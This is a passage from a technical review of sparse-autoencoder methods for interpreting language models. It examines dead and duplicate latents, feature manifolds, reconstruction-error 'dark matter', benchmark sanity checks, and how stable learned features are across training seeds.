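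The lowest rates of dead latents come from small dictionaries. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) used a dictionary of 9,216 latents on text embeddings from Google's Gemini, and AuxK reduced the share of dead latents from 29.4% to 0.4%. The 0.4% figure is an average over three runs and has a wide margin of error. Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries with no dead latents on every language model they tried.

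*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used AuxK throughout, but its dictionaries with few active latents took much longer to recover their dead ones, especially when the dictionaries were large. Some never recovered them all. High $\gamma$ can't explain dead latents in general, since GPT-2's $\gamma$ is low and Gao and colleagues already started their offset near the centre of the activations. Learning rates and sparsity penalties that are too high can also kill latents during training.

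### Dead on which text?

Anthropic and OpenAI both call a latent dead if it stays silent for ten million tokens. A latent that works perfectly but detects something very rare can fail this test. If it fires independently on one token in $m$, the chance that it stays silent for $T$ tokens is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{T} \approx e^{-T/m}.$$

For a concept at the largest Claude dictionary's threshold, one occurrence per 12 million tokens, this is $e^{-10/12}$, or about 43%.

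| Latent fires once per | Silent for 1 million tokens | Silent for 10 million | Silent for 250 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 37% | 0.005% | About 0% |
| 12 million tokens | 92% | 43% | About 0% |
| 100 million tokens | 99% | 90% | 8% |
| 1 billion tokens | 99.9% | 99% | 78% |

These figures are probably too low for real text, where mentions of a subject cluster. If a concept averages one mention per 12 million tokens but always appears five times in the same document, only one document per 60 million tokens contains it, and the latent has an 85% chance of not firing during the ten-million-token test.

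The test is therefore reliable for the smallest Claude dictionary, whose threshold is about one in a million, and doubtful for the largest. Some of the 22 million dead latents may be working detectors of rare features. It seems unlikely that most are, because OpenAI's remedies greatly reduced the share of dead latents, but only a longer test could measure the proportion. A longer test would barely change the count of latents killed by large constant entries. With $\gamma = 15$, lengthening the test from 100,000 tokens to ten million lowers the predicted share of ReLU deaths only from 39% to 36%.

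The choice of sample also matters when AuxK is in use, because the auxiliary loss trains whichever latents are silent. Gao and colleagues note that one firing per ten million tokens is in some sense the lowest rate their latents can have, although the small weight on the auxiliary loss may let some fire less often. Under the same independence assumption, a latent for something that occurs once in 50 million tokens would count as dead for 82% of training. During that time, AuxK could train it to reduce errors on more common text instead of representing its rare feature. A low share of dead latents shows that nearly every latent fires occasionally, but it may partly result from losing the rarest features.

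A latent can be matched between two networks only if it fires in the text used for matching. Wang and colleagues correlated latents over a million tokens. A latent that fires once in 12 million tokens has a 92% chance of never firing in a sample of that size. It would then have no correlation with anything and couldn't be matched, even if it had passed the test for being alive.

### Several latents for one thing

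Alive latents can duplicate each other. A common sparsity penalty is the sum of the activations, which is the same for one latent active at strength 2 as for two identical latents active at strength 1. The reconstruction is also the same, so the loss doesn't discourage duplicates. A penalty on the number of active latents discourages them because it is twice as large for the pair.

To find near-copies, Michaud and colleagues measured the cosine between each decoder vector and its nearest neighbour. In an SAE for the image network InceptionV1, trained with the first kind of penalty, a meaningful fraction of latents had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. In some of the Gemma Scope dictionaries, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In a dictionary of about 262,000 latents, all of these neighbours were dead, even over 250 million tokens. Near-copies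 with the same decoder direction therefore take up very little of that dictionary, but they can cause matching by cosine to pair a live latent with a dead one.

Comparing decoder vectors doesn't reveal every kind of duplicate latent. In a replication of Bricken and colleagues' one-layer experiment, about 60% of the latents formed a cluster that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of their encoder vectors pointed in the same direction, so they responded to much the same thing, but their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions. On one input, 95% of the cluster fired at once. Removing the cluster lowered the reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%. These latents were closer to one detector repeated thousands of times than to thousands of detectors of different rare features, which ranking them by firing rate would not show. Bricken and colleagues' own dictionary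 had a much smaller cluster, so it is unclear how common such clusters are.

Templeton and colleagues suggested saving computation by splitting a dictionary into parts and running only a few at a time, but this can also produce duplicate features. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested an existing design of this kind on GPT-2, with 24,576 latents in 32 parts and each token sent to one part. That design reconstructed activations no better than an ordinary TopK dictionary of 768 latents, which Xu and colleagues attribute to different parts learning the same features. Their own design uses several parts per token and reportedly cuts this redundancy by 99%. They tested it on one layer of one small model, so it is unclear whether it would work as well in a dictionary with millions of latents.

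Another problem is that one latent can respond to a mixture of features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on them, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than there are features. They point out that a dictionary this small can lower its squared error by blending several features into one latent. Their benchmark's uniqueness measure matches each latent to its closest true feature, then divides the number of different features matched by the number of latents. A dictionary with two latents matched to feature 1 and one matched to feature 2 scores 2/3. This measure, too, works only where the true features are known.

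### Splitting and new features

Feature splitting takes up latents more usefully. The smallest Claude dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven narrower ones. The number of alive latents grew at about the same rate, so San Francisco's share of the dictionary stayed roughly constant. If every latent had split at that rate, the largest dictionary would cover only the same subjects as the smallest, in finer detail.

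Some latents in larger dictionaries seem to represent new features that a smaller dictionary hadn't learned. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent in their two larger dictionaries. In the smallest dictionary, none of the nearest latents seem related to earthquakes. However, this comparison uses the directions of decoder vectors, so a latent elsewhere in the smallest dictionary could still respond to earthquakes.

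Whether splitting adds coverage depends on what the researcher wants to find. A separate latent for Alcatraz helps someone asking whether the network represents Alcatraz, but ten extra latents for San Francisco don't help someone asking about a subject that the smaller dictionary lacks. Two examples can't show how the rest of the largest dictionary divides between finer detail and new subjects.

### Features that are not a single direction

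Splitting could go on almost indefinitely if a feature takes a continuous range of values. The angle of a line in an image, for example, could correspond to a position on a circle in activation space. Researchers call such a multi-dimensional feature a feature manifold. Two directions are enough to describe a circle, but an SAE can lower its loss by placing many latents around it, each active on a short arc. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on an artificial circle and found that the circle could take up dozens of latents before the loss stopped falling.

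Whether this starves rarer features depends on two rates. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a manifold with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that the loss falls slowly, so there is always a little more to gain from another latent. The marginal gain from adding one to a manifold of frequency $p$ is about

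$$p\,\beta\, n^{-(1+\beta)}.$$

If a manifold is present on 10% of tokens, with $\beta = 0.05$ and 1,000 latents already assigned to it, adding another latent lowers the average loss by about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, this lowers the loss more than using the latent for any new feature of strength 1 that occurs less than once in about 280,000 tokens.

The critical condition is $\beta < \alpha$. If all features are manifolds of this kind, the number of features $D$ that a dictionary of $N$ latents discovers then grows as

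$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

so the share of latents that find something new falls towards zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents discover only five times as many features. If $\beta > \alpha$, discovery keeps pace with dictionary size. A single manifold can be enough to cause trouble. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with a small $\beta$ and all others were ordinary features, a dictionary of 100 million latents discovered only 3 million.

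Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this situation, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real network. They suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, based on the firing rates of Gemma Scope latents. But by their own definition, the slopes they measured equal $-(1+\alpha)$, and both slopes are shallower than −1, so $\alpha$ is negative and these dictionaries are in the harmless case. Neither reading is strong evidence, since latents correspond only imperfectly to features.

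Their evidence on $\beta$ is more informative. An SAE can keep adding latents to a hollow sphere, where every point is the same distance from the centre. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was only about 0.05. When the feature also varied in strength, as features in real networks seem to, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. A circle would take up about four latents instead of dozens. The researchers consider this the strongest argument against starvation. It makes manifolds a less pressing worry than dead latents, though it comes from artificial data.

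### Equal sizes, unequal coverage

Dictionary size therefore overstates coverage. Researchers can measure coverage directly in ESM3, a protein model, because biologists already have lists of concepts it should represent. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 of these concepts had a latent that detected them well. An ordinary dictionary of 8,192 latents captured 73. A mean-centred dictionary of only 2,048 latents captured 100, and quadrupling its size to 8,192 added just 27 more.

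The share of dead latents also varies between networks, and even within ESM3 it ranged from under 20% to over 80% depending on the layer. Suppose a researcher compares two networks using dictionaries of 32,000 latents each, with every latent alive in the first but only 9,600 alive in the second. If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet carries over, the threshold is about one in 32,000 tokens for the first dictionary and one in 9,600 for the second. The comparison would then produce misleading orphans, just as if the dictionaries differed in size. To interpret these orphans, the researcher needs the number of alive latents in each dictionary and the sample used to count them. Even then, the count is only an upper limit on how many features a dictionary can distinguish.

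## What does the reconstruction error say about features that were not learned?

An unlearned feature shows up in the reconstruction error, as feature 3 did for network B in the toy example, unless other latents happen to cover it. The errors of real SAEs also contain noise, mistakes in estimating feature strengths, and perhaps structure that no dictionary could learn. Researchers have to separate these parts to use the error as evidence about missing features.

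### Two meanings of dark matter

Olah uses "dark matter" for features too rare for a dictionary to learn. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use it for unexplained variance. A dictionary can miss many rare features and still leave very little variance unexplained, or the reverse.

Suppose unlearned feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and carries a share $s_i$ of the activation variance on those tokens. Together, the unlearned features then add

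$$\sum_i p_i\, s_i$$

to the unexplained variance. A feature that is active on 1 token in 10 million and carries 10% of the variance there adds 10⁻⁷ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁸, or one part in 100 million. A million such features add only 1%.

| Unlearned features | Frequency of each | Share of variance where present | Added unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 10% | 0.000001% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 10% | 1% |
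| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 10% | 10% |

Ten common features therefore add ten times as much as a million rare ones. The third row uses Olah's rough figure of a billion features. The 0.3% is the share each feature would have if about 300 equally strong features were active on every token.

The sum assumes that tokens with a rare feature have about as much variance as other tokens, that the unlearned features are at right angles to each other and to the rest of the error (so that squared lengths add up), and that no other latent picks up part of a missing feature. If several missing features point in similar directions and occur together, they add more error than the formula gives, and if existing latents partly cover them, they add less. Neither correction would make a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens noticeable in an average error.

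The reconstruction error can also be large when no feature is missing. In the toy dictionary with all three latents, a token might have features 1 and 2 both at strength 1. Interference halves both readings, so the dictionary rebuilds the activation at half its length, leaving a quarter of the squared length as error. A bigger dictionary would not fix this by finding another feature, because there are no others to find.

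### Predicting the error from the activation

When Gao and colleagues plotted squared error against dictionary size, the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Some of the error might therefore remain however large the dictionary becomes. Engels and colleagues wanted to know what this remainder consists of. In their model, an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense part, which could be random noise or anything else that a few directions can't capture. If the SAE learns only the $m$ most common features, its error has three components:

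$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i>m} w_i \mathbf{y}_i + \text{dense part} + \text{introduced error}$$

The first component consists of the unlearned features, with directions $\mathbf{y}_i$ and strengths $w_i$. The introduced error covers the SAE's mistakes on features it learned, such as a wrong strength or a slightly wrong direction.

Nobody can observe these components separately in a real network, so Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error from the activation. They fitted a matrix $B$ and an offset so that $B\mathbf{x}$ plus the offset is as close as possible to the error vector. If an unlearned feature is orthogonal to everything else, a matrix that projects onto its direction reproduces its part of the error exactly. Introduced error is harder to predict this way because the SAE is a nonlinear function of the activation.

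When features are in superposition, a linear map can fail to predict the error exactly even if the whole error comes from an unlearned feature. In the toy example, $d_3 = -(d_1 + d_2)$, so any matrix that returns zero for features 1 and 2 also returns zero for feature 3. If some tokens carry no feature, the offset must be zero too, and no linear map can predict the error exactly. So although a good linear prediction is some evidence of unlearned features, a poor one doesn't rule them out.

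Engels and colleagues used public SAEs for the 2 and 9 billion parameter Gemma 2 models and for Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted the regressions on 150,000 of them and tested the predictions on the rest. The predictions explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors (R²), with lower values for larger dictionaries and for those with a higher L0.

Shrinkage can explain only part of the error that the regression predicts. In shrinkage, the SAE gets the directions right but the strengths too low, and the reconstructions in Gemma Scope are in fact about 10% shorter than the activations. If shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine near 1, but the measured cosine was about 0.5.

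The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with an R² between 70% and 95% outside the first and last few layers. There is a reason to expect this if the error consists of features. Suppose the features lie at right angles and feature $i$ always has strength $s_i$ when it is present. The squared length is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features present, which equals the dot product of the activation with $\sum_i s_i \mathbf{y}_i$. Varying strengths and overlapping directions make the prediction less exact. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token or the number of active latents, did worse than the full activation except in the earliest layers.

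Dictionaries of different sizes also have large errors on much the same tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's error on that token. This fits better with a large component of the error that dictionary size hardly affects than with error that comes mostly from individual rare features. If rare features caused most of the error, a larger dictionary would reduce it on the tokens whose features it had learned and leave it unchanged on the others.

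### How much of the error comes from unlearned features?

The regression divides the error into a linear part, $B\mathbf{x}$, and a nonlinear part, the remainder. Suppose a small dictionary leaves 30% of the activation variance unexplained and the regression predicts two thirds of the error. The linear part is then 20% of the activation variance and the nonlinear part is 10%. If a larger dictionary leaves 20% unexplained and the regression predicts half of that, both parts are 10%, so only the linear part has shrunk.

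These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern that Engels and colleagues found in the middle layers of both Gemma models. At a fixed L0, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant while dictionaries grew more than tenfold. At other layers it fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. A higher L0 reduced it.

If only the linear part shrinks as a dictionary learns more features, then the unlearned features must be in the linear part. But the linear part can also contain dense structure that no dictionary will learn, so its size alone doesn't give the share of unlearned features. To estimate that share, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the unexplained variance of SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

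$$U(m) = c + k\,m^{-\gamma}$$

Here $m$ is the dictionary size, and $c$ is the unexplained variance that would remain with an infinitely large dictionary. They attribute the rest of the current unexplained variance, $k\,m^{-\gamma}$, to absent features. The fitted $c$ was higher than the nonlinear part, which suggests that some linear error would remain even with a very large dictionary.

The absent-feature share is an extrapolation, because no dictionary comes near the size at which the curve would be flat. Small changes in the data can move $c$ a long way. Suppose dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents leave 30%, 25% and 22% of the variance unexplained. Each improvement is 0.6 times the previous one, so the curve levels off at 17.5%, and absent features account for 4.5 percentage points of the largest dictionary's error. If the last measurement were half a point lower,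 at 21.5%, the curve would level off at about 13.3%, and the absent share would almost double to 8.2 points.

The curve fit also assumes that every improvement from a larger dictionary comes from a newly learned feature. But larger dictionaries split existing latents, learn combinations and place more latents around feature manifolds, all of which can lower the error without adding a feature. Conversely, if a larger share of the latents die in the largest dictionaries, the curve flattens too early and the estimate comes out too low. The million rare features in the table above would barely affect even a perfect fit.

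Engels and colleagues checked their method on artificial activations, which were the reconstructions from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. Every feature in these activations is known, since each is one of the SAE's own latents. The researchers passed the reconstructions through the SAE again with some latents switched off to imitate unlearned features. They also added random noise to the input to imitate the dense part, and to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimated dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise and 0.10 with the output noise. The estimated introduced error had a correlation of 0.14 with the input noise and 0.90 with the output noise.

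A second check failed. They built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and imitated an SAE by leaving out some of the directions. They added no noise, so all the error came from missing features. The variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear prediction together should have stayed constant as more features went missing. Instead it dipped in the middle of the range, which the method would classify as nonlinear error.

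The researchers suspect that random directions lack some of the structure of real SAE latents, and other work has found that random vectors are a poor substitute for real activations. They may be right, but the first check has the opposite weakness, because it uses only features that an SAE has already learned. The second check also had 25 features per dimension, far more than the first, and features that no SAE has learned could be more crowded than the learned ones. The linear share is therefore reasonable evidence that a dictionary has missed something, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much of the error comes from absent features.

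### What the nonlinear part contains

If the nonlinear part of the error contained no features, missing features would have to be elsewhere. Engels and colleagues tested whether it did by training new SAEs on each part of the error from a dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60. The two parts were roughly equal in size. After about 100 million tokens of training, the SAE for the linear part left 54% of its variance unexplained, and the SAE for the nonlinear part left 59%. The latents trained on linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability, measured by how well a language model could predict their activity from a short explanation.

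Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. The SAE for the nonlinear part still explained 41% of its variance, so that part has considerable structure. The length test shows a clearer contrast, since the squared length of the nonlinear part was notably harder to predict than that of the linear part across 329 SAEs. This comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because the linear part is the activation multiplied by a matrix and so inherits the activation's structure. The results suggest that the nonlinear part contains a smaller proportion of unlearned features, but they don't show that it contains none.

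The network seems to use the nonlinear part of the error, so researchers can't dismiss it as harmless noise. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction and let the network continue from there, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

Some of the error could arise because the right latents exist but the encoder selects the wrong ones. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search for the best combination of latents on each token, using the same number of active latents as before. This inference-time optimisation reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. A poor encoder therefore seems to explain little of the nonlinear error, although a greedy search can also miss the best combination.

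Some of the nonlinear error may come from earlier in the network. SAEs trained on the components that feed into layer 20 predicted between 4% and 14% of it. The layer's own reconstruction predicted 50%, but that figure is less informative than it looks because the nonlinear error is calculated from that reconstruction.

### Narrower training text

If the linear part of the error contains features that were too rare to learn, training on text where they are more common should shrink that part. Suppose medical text makes up 1% of a general collection. A medical term that occurs once in 10 million tokens overall then occurs once in 100,000 tokens of the medical text. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with 262,000 alive latents would probably learn a feature for the term from the medical text but not from the general collection.

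In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tried this with about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google trained on general text. At a similar L0, the medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance, and a linear map could predict less of their error. The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, among others. Most of the examples from Gemma Scope were more general, such as the word "often" or the articles "a" and "an".

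We would expect this result if the general dictionaries had missed learnable medical features, but some of the gain may come from the format of the questions rather than their medical content. O'Neill and colleagues put all the questions into a uniform format, and an SAE trained on that format would reconstruct it better than one that had seldom seen it. A fairer control would be an SAE trained on equally repetitive questions about another subject.

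O'Neill and colleagues also describe the remaining nonlinear error as smaller, but they report a higher nonlinear share of the activation variance than for Gemma Scope. By their definition, a higher value means that more variance remains. The reduction in linear error is therefore the more reliable result.

The small residual can't support O'Neill and colleagues' conclusion that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature needed for its domain. A disease mentioned once in 10 million tokens of medical text would add almost nothing to the reconstruction error, whether or not the dictionary had a latent for the disease. Narrower text is still a sensible choice for a comparison limited to one subject, as long as the researcher uses it for both networks' dictionaries.

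### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

A low error could still be useful if it showed that a dictionary had learned at least the common features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations with known features. They planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and activated about 20 on each sample. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, one for each planted feature, and a target L0 of 20 to match the sparsity of the data. They then counted the planted features that had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

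They tried TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents across a batch, not the number on each sample. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activation on their own.

In the first test, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features (BatchTopK found 3). TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the information was available in the data and the other three had reconstructed the activations in a different way. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit allows fewer such alternatives.

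In the second test, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 300,000. All four SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The planted frequencies allow a rough check on where the explained variance came from. If each SAE recovered the most common features, the 8% recovered by the weaker SAEs account for a little over half of all feature activity, and the 43% recovered by TopK account for about 99%. Yet TopK and the weaker SAEs left the same share of the variance unexplained, 29%. Nearly all of TopK's error must then come from reconstructing learned features inaccurately, since the features it missed are hardly ever active. In the weaker SAEs, latents that match no planted feature must have supplied part of the reconstruction.

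Suppose a researcher compared one of the weaker dictionaries with the TopK dictionary, thinking they came from two different networks. The two would have the same explained variance, size and L0, but about four fifths of the features that TopK had recovered would have no counterpart in the weaker dictionary, even though both were trained on the same data.

TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, where its results were no more distinctive than those of the other types. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the simplified set-up. They also argue that a more realistic test could only be harder, because the features in theirs activate independently. That isn't obvious, because 100 dimensions is unusually few. Random directions in $d$ dimensions have cosines of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so 19 other active features interfere with the measurement of any one feature by about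 $\sqrt{19/100}$, or nearly half its strength. A real network with thousands of dimensions could have much less interference. The experiment shows that explained variance doesn't always track recovery, but its recovery rates don't apply to real networks.

### Reconstructing real activations from nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately restricted ones on real activations, where the true features are unknown. The activations came from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and the dictionaries had 73,728 latents. One restricted version kept the decoder vectors at their random starting values throughout training. Another, the soft-frozen decoder, let each vector move but kept its cosine with its starting direction at 0.8 or above. A third froze the encoder, so training could change only the latents' activation thresholds and what they contributed to the reconstruction.

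| JumpReLU SAE, L0 of 160 | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.85 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 |

The soft-frozen result is the most troubling for anyone who relies on reconstruction. In 2,304 dimensions, a given feature direction has practically no chance of lying within reach of any starting vector. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the SAE must be combining nearly random directions efficiently instead of finding the features.

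The restriction is looser than it sounds, however, because a vector can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction. A latent with such a decoder vector could respond to the right feature even though the vector pointed mostly elsewhere. The cosine of 0.6 is below the usual 0.7 threshold for matching decoder vectors, so a comparison would count the feature as missing. Either way, an explained variance of 0.79 doesn't show that the decoder contains the network's feature directions.

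The ordinary and handicapped SAEs differ even less on other common measures. Automated interpretability scores were 0.90 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. This small difference makes the 5-point gap between the linear and nonlinear error in Engels and colleagues' experiment harder to interpret. The soft-frozen version also did about as well as the ordinary SAE when the researchers used latents to change a single fact in the network's output, such as the country a city belongs to.

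Explained variance still carries some information. Ordinary SAEs scored higher on it than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues tested for statistical significance. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs fail. They recommend training frozen versions alongside any new SAE and measuring the gap.

### A larger artificial test

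SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, avoids some of the objections to the 100-dimensional test. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active at a time. By the same estimate, this reduces interference to about a fifth of a feature's strength. Many features belong to hierarchies, so a feature for a dog breed, for example, could be active only when the feature for dogs is. Other features tend to occur together.

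Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types of SAE on this benchmark too. They measured recovery by the average cosine between true features and their closest learned directions. An unrelated direction would score roughly 0.15 by chance.

| SAE | Explained variance, 20 latents active | Cosine, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 latents active | Cosine, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
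| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

SAEs with an explained variance of 0.89 or 0.90 can have a cosine of 0.49 or 0.64, so explained variance alone isn't enough to judge how well an SAE has recovered the features. But SAEs with higher explained variance nearly always have a higher cosine too. In these results, the dictionary with the lowest error was also the best one.

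Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own results contradict that. In their experiments, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each to reduce the error left by the previous ones, reconstructed best but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. With more overlap between features, a flexible encoder can find more combinations of wrong latents that add up to the right activation.

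Matryoshka SAEs came last in one team's experiments and first in the other's. The teams used different training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified the method to reduce dead latents. Rankings of SAE types on this benchmark evidently depend on training details, so neither ranking reliably predicts which type will miss fewer features in a real network.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether latents were active on the right samples. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best SAEs scored about 0.88. Linear probes trained on labelled examples averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to detect these features more accurately than the SAEs did. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because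 they had labels and covered only common features.

The benchmark's realism is hard to judge. Every feature is a single direction by construction, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose the number of features, the correlations and the depth of the hierarchies without knowing what these are in any language model. They chose the overlap between features to resemble that of a billion features in a network about the size of Gemma 2 2B. They regard the benchmark as a best case for SAEs and warn that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to include.

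The benchmark is an especially favourable case for rare features because its base frequencies go down only to 1 in 2,000 samples, whereas the largest Claude dictionary's threshold is about 1 in 12 million tokens. Adding features as rare as 1 in 12 million would hardly change any SAE's explained variance, and testing whether an SAE had learned them would take far more than the 200 million samples in the benchmark's standard training run.

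## How often does a second dictionary miss features of the same network?

When researchers compare two networks, both the network and the dictionary differ. To control for the dictionary, they train two SAEs on the activations of one network and match the latents in the same way. Any orphan latents, meaning those without a match, must then be due to the dictionaries or the matching rule.

In the strictest comparison, both SAEs are trained on the same data in the same order and differ only in their seed. Some public dictionaries don't meet this condition. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so matches between two of them may partly reflect their common starting weights.

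The control can't reveal features that both dictionaries miss, which will probably include the rarest ones.

### Nine seeds on Pythia

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth layer's MLP in Pythia 160M. The MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. They paired the latents one to one with the Hungarian algorithm. Only 42% of latents had a counterpart under their strict rule for encoder and decoder vectors. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

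The choice of threshold explains only part of this. The average cosine was 0.33 where the encoder and decoder pairings disagreed, so a slightly lower threshold would still leave most of these latents unmatched.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs with new seeds. About 35% of latents were orphans in all eight comparisons. If every latent had the same independent 58% chance of being an orphan in each comparison, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would be orphans in all eight. Latents therefore differ greatly in how often they recur, and a latent with no partner in one new dictionary will often have none in the next. The share of orphans fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it much better than one that falls to zero. Together, the nine dictionaries contain roughly 100,000 latents that appear in only one, about three times as many as a single dictionary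 holds.

Some of these orphans seem to capture real features. Latents that recurred in more dictionaries had higher automated interpretability scores on average, but one orphan scored 0.87. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. If the two dictionaries had come from different networks, a researcher could easily have concluded that only one network represents these abbreviations.

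Firing frequency predicts which latents recur, but not reliably. The latents that fired most often had partners in all eight other dictionaries and the rarest had none, so rarity is a reason to distrust an orphan. Between these extremes, however, many orphans fired more often than the average latent with eight partners.

### Ninety-six seeds on GPT-2

With nine seeds, a latent's chance of recurring is hard to estimate. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. They took one SAE as the anchor and counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7:

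$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a match for latent } i}{95}$$

The average of this reappearance rate was about 0.75, but few latents were near the average. Many recurred in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller, separate group recurred in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. By this definition, about 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. (Another of their tables gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size.)

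Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, or about once in 560 tokens, and stable ones on 0.44%. If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet carries over, a dictionary with 16,384 alive latents is large enough to include concepts about 30 times rarer than the average unstable latent. Limited dictionary size is therefore probably not the main reason these latents fail to recur, although many of them could be much rarer than average.

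The two groups also respond to different things. Explanations of unstable latents mostly describe spelling, such as "wr" or "Tro" at the start of a word. Explanations of stable latents more often describe phrases and meanings, such as "no longer" or words for storage tanks. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the unstable group's explanations and 32% of the stable group's. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy, though the test covered only 100 latents.

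Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much stable and unstable latents matter by switching them off. They switched off four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less. Removing the unstable latents barely reduced the explained variance and had only a modest effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. A dictionary therefore loses little by missing one unstable latent, which helps explain why training doesn't settle on a particular set of them. Unstable latents could still matter in a comparison, because a feature that matters only in unusual situations would also have little effect on ordinary text.

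### Why the two match rates differ

The 42% on Pythia and the 75% on GPT-2 both estimate the chance that a latent from one dictionary has a match in another. The two estimates come from different networks, dictionary sizes and training lengths. One-to-one pairing does not explain the gap between them, because Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their matching with the Hungarian algorithm and got almost the same matched latents.

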